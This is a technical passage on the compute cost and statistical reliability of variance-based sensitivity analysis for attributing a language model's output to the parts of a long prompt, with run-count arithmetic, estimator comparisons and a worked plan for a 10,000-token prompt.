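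Even with better scores, wording still affected the circuits. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may therefore be unattainable. Méloux and colleagues found that rephrasing changed circuits much less on the other two tasks, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over sets of prompts.

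Global sensitivity analysis could also help by treating the researcher's choices as the inputs. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small and found 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. They did not measure how much each setting contributed to this variation. A researcher could do so by testing every combination of, say, three scoring methods, two ways of averaging, two replacements and ten templates, and calculating Sobol' indices for each connection's score. If the template explained most of the variance, the model probably used the connection only for some wordings. If the scoring method did, the connection's apparent importance would depend mainly on how the researcher measured it.

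## What does global analysis cost on a large model?

A variance-based analysis of one long prompt can take from a few hundred to several million runs of the model. The number depends mainly on how many parts of the prompt the researcher scores separately and how small an effect they want to detect.

### The basic arithmetic

The standard scheme takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs and N random rows. With N = 1,000, scoring every token in a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,002,000 forward passes. Grouping the tokens into 20 sentences reduces this to 22,000. At ten forward passes a second, the token analysis would take 28 hours and the sentence analysis 37 minutes. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass in either case.

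If a fair coin decides whether a mask keeps each part, a part's old and new values match half the time, so about half of the altered copies are identical to the original row. If the output isn't random, the researcher can skip these duplicates, which lowers the two totals to about 502,000 and 12,000.

Rearranging the runs saves little more. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) compares three designs for estimating total indices. Using a fresh pair of runs for every comparison takes 2Nk runs. Comparing k altered copies with a shared starting point takes N(k + 1), and changing one input after another in a continuous chain takes Nk + 1. The chain needs about half as many runs as the fresh pairs, but the number of runs still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

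Access to the model can matter more, because some closed models do not return log-probabilities, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out. The researcher may then have to sample several answers for each mask. With 40 samples per mask, the default in the method of Rauba and colleagues, the sentence analysis needs 880,000 runs instead of 22,000. With log-probabilities, even a long answer needs no extra runs, because the researcher can append the original answer to each masked prompt and get the probability of every token in that answer from one forward pass.

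### Grouping

A group's index does not show which of its members affected the output, but the researcher can find out by splitting only the most influential groups. Suppose three of the 20 sentences account for nearly all the variance and have 50 tokens each. Analysing those 150 tokens, with the other sentences left in place, takes 152,000 runs. The two stages together take 174,000 runs, about a sixth of the number needed to score every token from the start.

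The same method works with Morris screening. *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (Van Stein, Raponi et al., 2022) describes a version that moves all the inputs in a group at once. But opposing effects within a group can cancel and be missed. If one sentence in a paragraph supports an answer and another counts equally against it, removing the whole paragraph may leave the answer unchanged.

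### Screening before measuring

For a language model, screening with an ordinary gradient takes less compute than Morris screening or the derivative bound. If the gradient narrows 1,000 tokens to 50, the variance analysis takes 52,000 runs. But the gradient may discard repeated facts, which are among the best reasons to do a variance analysis.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a more reliable way to screen for the effects of removing single tokens. The method fades each token out gradually by masking attention scores, so the output can be written as a Taylor series. Backpropagation gives the linear terms exactly. The method then differentiates the gradient again along random directions to estimate the higher-order terms and the uncertainty of each token's estimate. Finally, it actually removes the tokens with the most uncertain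 estimates.

Surprisingly, the number of calls does not grow with the length of the prompt. This relies on an assumption called stability, which limits the combined size of the higher-order terms. To see why that helps, suppose the squared uncertainties of all the tokens add up to at most 1. Then no more than 100 tokens can have a squared uncertainty above 0.01, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. For an error of about ε, the number of calls is proportional to

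√(log(1/ε)) / ε

This is about 215 for ε = 0.01 and 2,600 for ε = 0.001, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for any method with the same access to the model's derivatives.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unknown whether stability holds in much larger models. Each call also takes more computation than a plain gradient. Because this screen estimates the effect of single removals, it could discard repeated facts too.

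### Surrogates

A surrogate reduces the computation needed because researchers can calculate the sensitivity indices from it instead of from the model. But the surrogates Lee and colleagues built for their aerosol model interpolated between parameter values, and a mask has no intermediate values.

ProxySPEX uses decision trees, which do suit masks. At the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, it would take about 20,000 to 80,000 runs for 1,000 tokens, or 170 to 700 for 20 sentences. SPEX can run with as few as 2,688 masks for about 1,000 words, a sixteenth of its usual number. Kang and colleagues found that even with so few masks, it often beat fits without interactions.

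Gradients could also supply some of the data for a surrogate. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang (2026) used them to approximate the effect of retraining a model without some of its training tasks. Surrogates that included pairwise interactions correlated 25% better with actual removals than linear ones. Removing a sentence from a prompt may be too large a change for this approximation, so that use would need separate testing.

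Evaluating a surrogate a million times does not correct its mistakes, so the researcher should test it on new masks and report how much of the variance it explains.

### Using runs made for another purpose

Given-data methods estimate indices from runs that already exist. For each input, the researcher sorts the runs by that input's value and divides them into bins. If the input matters, runs in the same bin should have similar outputs. The estimate is

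Sᵢ ≈ 1 − (average variance within bins) / (total variance)

These methods reuse the same N runs for every input, so the number of runs does not depend on the number of inputs, k. In practice, they mostly give first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples.

*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to neural networks on simulated analog chips. These chips store weights as electrical conductances, and programming them introduces random errors. Greater precision takes more energy, so the researchers wanted to know which weights needed that precision. They could observe the errors but not choose them, so they could not use the standard scheme.

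One network, which detects bright spots in satellite images, had 10,696 weights. Portone and colleagues analyzed it with 50,000 runs. The standard scheme with 1,000 rows would have needed 10.7 million. The other, an image classifier, had 174,128 weights and took 750,000 runs. Storing all its inputs at once would have required about a terabyte of memory, so they processed the runs in batches of 10,000.

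For each bin, their program keeps only the number of runs, the mean output and the sum of squared deviations from that mean. It merges two batches with n₁ and n₂ runs as follows:

new sum = sum₁ + sum₂ + n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (mean₂ − mean₁)²

For example, outputs of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a sum of squared deviations from that mean of 2. Outputs of 5 and 7 have a mean of 6 and the same sum of squared deviations. The merged sum is 2 + 2 + 1 × 16 = 20, the same as for all four outputs together. The program can then discard the individual runs.

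Researchers usually choose bins that hold equal numbers of runs, and Portone and colleagues found that this can bias the result. For example, if an output equals X², where X has a standard normal distribution, then X determines the output completely and its index is 1. With 50 equally filled bins, the two outermost bins cover everything beyond about ±2.05, and the output varies a lot within them. The method treats that variation as if X had not caused it, so the estimate is about 0.93. More runs do not help unless the researcher also uses more bins. In a similar test, Portone and colleagues still found substantial bias with 100,000 runs.

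Equal-width bins reduced the problem because the outermost bins held few runs and so had little weight. They are not always better, because the best bins depend on where the output changes fastest, and narrow bins contain fewer runs, which makes the estimates noisier.

None of this affects masks, because each part of the prompt is either present or absent and two bins are enough. With fair-coin masks, the estimate becomes

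Sᵢ ≈ (average output with the part − average output without it)² / (4 × total variance)

A researcher who has already run ProxySPEX on a prompt can estimate every first-order index without running the model again. Researchers could also use logs of real requests, but the words in them depend on one another, which makes the indices harder to interpret.

### Effective dimension

A prompt with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples. If only 100 of these combinations matter, a few thousand runs might be enough to find them. But no practical number of runs would be enough if the variance came from thousands of interactions, each among 50 parts. Surrogates therefore need the model to have a low effective dimension, a measure of how many inputs account for most of the variance and how many of them interact at a time.

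Hoyt and Owen measure this with the mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by the term's share of the variance. For the earlier function X₁ + X₂X₃, it is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The mean dimension also equals the sum of the total indices, so anyone who has estimated all of them only has to add them up.

Hoyt and Owen found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 in a handwritten-digit classifier that takes 784 pixels as input. Even at 2.0, interactions among 100 or more pixels could account for at most about 1% of the variance.

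For language models, the best evidence comes from short prompts, where Kang and colleagues could fit every interaction up to a given size. The table shows the share of variance explained:

| Largest interaction included | Film reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 38% |
| Pairs | 96% | 63% |
| Triples | 99% | 77% |
| Groups of four | 100% | 84% |

These figures imply a mean dimension of about 1.2 for the reviews and at least 2.4 for HotpotQA. The review figure comes from a small classifier, so the gap reflects the model as well as the task. Long prompts have too many triples to fit. In reviews of over 1,000 words, SPEX used an average of only 82 coefficients, but the 29% of the variance it left unexplained could include interactions of any size.

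Other evidence for low effective dimension depends partly on its assumptions. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) found most of the variance at low orders in a protein model, but it searched only for interactions of up to five parts. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which a few interactions, mostly small ones, can reproduce a network's output on every masked input. One condition is that the network does not rely on extremely large interactions, so the result assumes much of what we want to find out.

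Some tasks are designed so that the answer depends on interactions between inputs. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, told Llama-3.1-8B that an event lasts from one month to another, then asked when an equally long event starting in a third month would end. They varied the three months independently and decomposed the model's activations into main effects and interactions. From about layer 18 of 32, removing the three-way interaction sharply reduced accuracy. Keeping only that interaction and the mean made the model more accurate than it was without intervention.

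This makes sense because knowing any two of the months leaves all 12 answers equally likely. In a model that always answered correctly, the three-way interaction would account for all the variance in whether the answer was July, so measuring only main effects and pairwise interactions would find nothing.

Effective dimension can also vary within a model. When Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the last three layers than in the first three. They tested each mask on a whole set of questions, so the experiment took many more forward passes than there were masks.

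### Sampling error

Indices need error bars because a new set of masks might change their order. The usual method is the bootstrap, which redraws the rows at random with replacement and recalculates the indices, several hundred times. Each redrawn row should keep its altered copies, because one unusual starting point affects all of them. For large samples, *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013) derives approximate confidence intervals that can be used instead. If the conclusion is about many prompts, the error bars must also include the variation between prompts, which more masks on one prompt will not reduce.

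Small first-order indices are the hardest to estimate. With random masks, the typical error as a fraction of the index is roughly 2/√(S × N), where S is the index and N is the number of runs. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 4,000 runs for an index of 0.1, but 400,000 for an index of 0.001. If 1,000 tokens contributed equally and independently, each would have an index of 0.001.

Owen (2012), in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*, explains that the classic first-order formula subtracts the squared mean from an average of products, so a small index is a small difference between two large numbers. His alternative multiplies two differences, each between runs that differ only in the input of interest, so both are small when the input hardly matters. In one test, it was over 4,000 times as efficient as an earlier formula for an index of 0.048. In another, it was about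 five times as efficient for an index of 0.010 but a quarter less efficient for one of 0.165.

Small total indices are easier to estimate because Jansen's formula averages squared differences. If an input has no effect, every difference is zero and so is the estimate. If removing a part always changes the output by the same amount, the typical error with 1,000 rows is about 3% of the index, however small the index is.

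Noise also adds up across inputs. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose first-order indices sum to 0.35. With 1,000 runs, the positive estimates summed to 4.37. They assumed that negative estimates came from inputs with almost no effect, and used the spread of those estimates to estimate the standard deviation of the noise. They then discarded every index below four times that value. The sum fell to 0.18, which is too low because this also removed some real effects. With 100,000 runs, the sum was 0.29.

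In the satellite network, the filter kept 209 of the 10,696 weights, and their indices summed to 0.96. A slightly looser filter gave a sum of 1.14. True first-order indices of independent inputs can't sum to more than 1, so some noise had passed the looser filter. In the image classifier, the filter kept 1,205 weights, with indices summing to 0.28. Portone and colleagues think interactions probably account for much of the remaining variance.

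### A plan for one long prompt

As an illustration, suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens in 400 sentences, and a researcher wants to know which sentences make the model prefer one answer to another. The output is the difference between the two answers' logits.

The researcher first computes gradient × input and GIM scores, totals each score by sentence, and picks 12 sentences that score highly on either. The researcher then groups the other 388 into eight blocks of 48 or 49, so the analysis can still detect anything the gradients missed.

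The 12 sentences and eight blocks are the 20 inputs for the variance analysis. The researcher uses 500 rows of fair-coin masks with each of two kinds of replacement text. This gives 2 × 500 × 22 = 22,000 masks, of which about 12,000 need a new run. If a block's total index is clearly above zero, the researcher splits the block into seven smaller groups and repeats the analysis with 26 inputs, which takes about 15,000 more runs.

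Finally, the researcher tests every combination of keeping or removing the five inputs with the highest total indices, leaving everything else in place. This checks whether the findings hold when most of the prompt is intact. The researcher also removes each of the 400 sentences on its own as another check.

| Stage | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Screen with two gradient methods | 2 | 2 |
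| Measure indices for 20 inputs | about 12,000 | 0 |
| Test all combinations of five inputs, with both replacements | 64 | 0 |
| Remove each sentence once | 400 | 0 |

At one forward pass a second, the whole plan takes about three and a half hours. With the same number of rows, measuring all 400 sentences separately would take over two days, and measuring all 10,000 tokens would take about 58 days.

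Measuring the indices takes almost all the time. The 400 single removals take so little time by comparison that the researcher could do them first and use them alongside the gradients for screening. Gradients save much more time when the parts are tokens, since removing each token once would take 10,000 runs. Replacing the standard scheme with ProxySPEX would cut the measuring stage to about 1,400 runs and the whole plan to about half an hour, but its trees might miss an interaction like the one between the three months.
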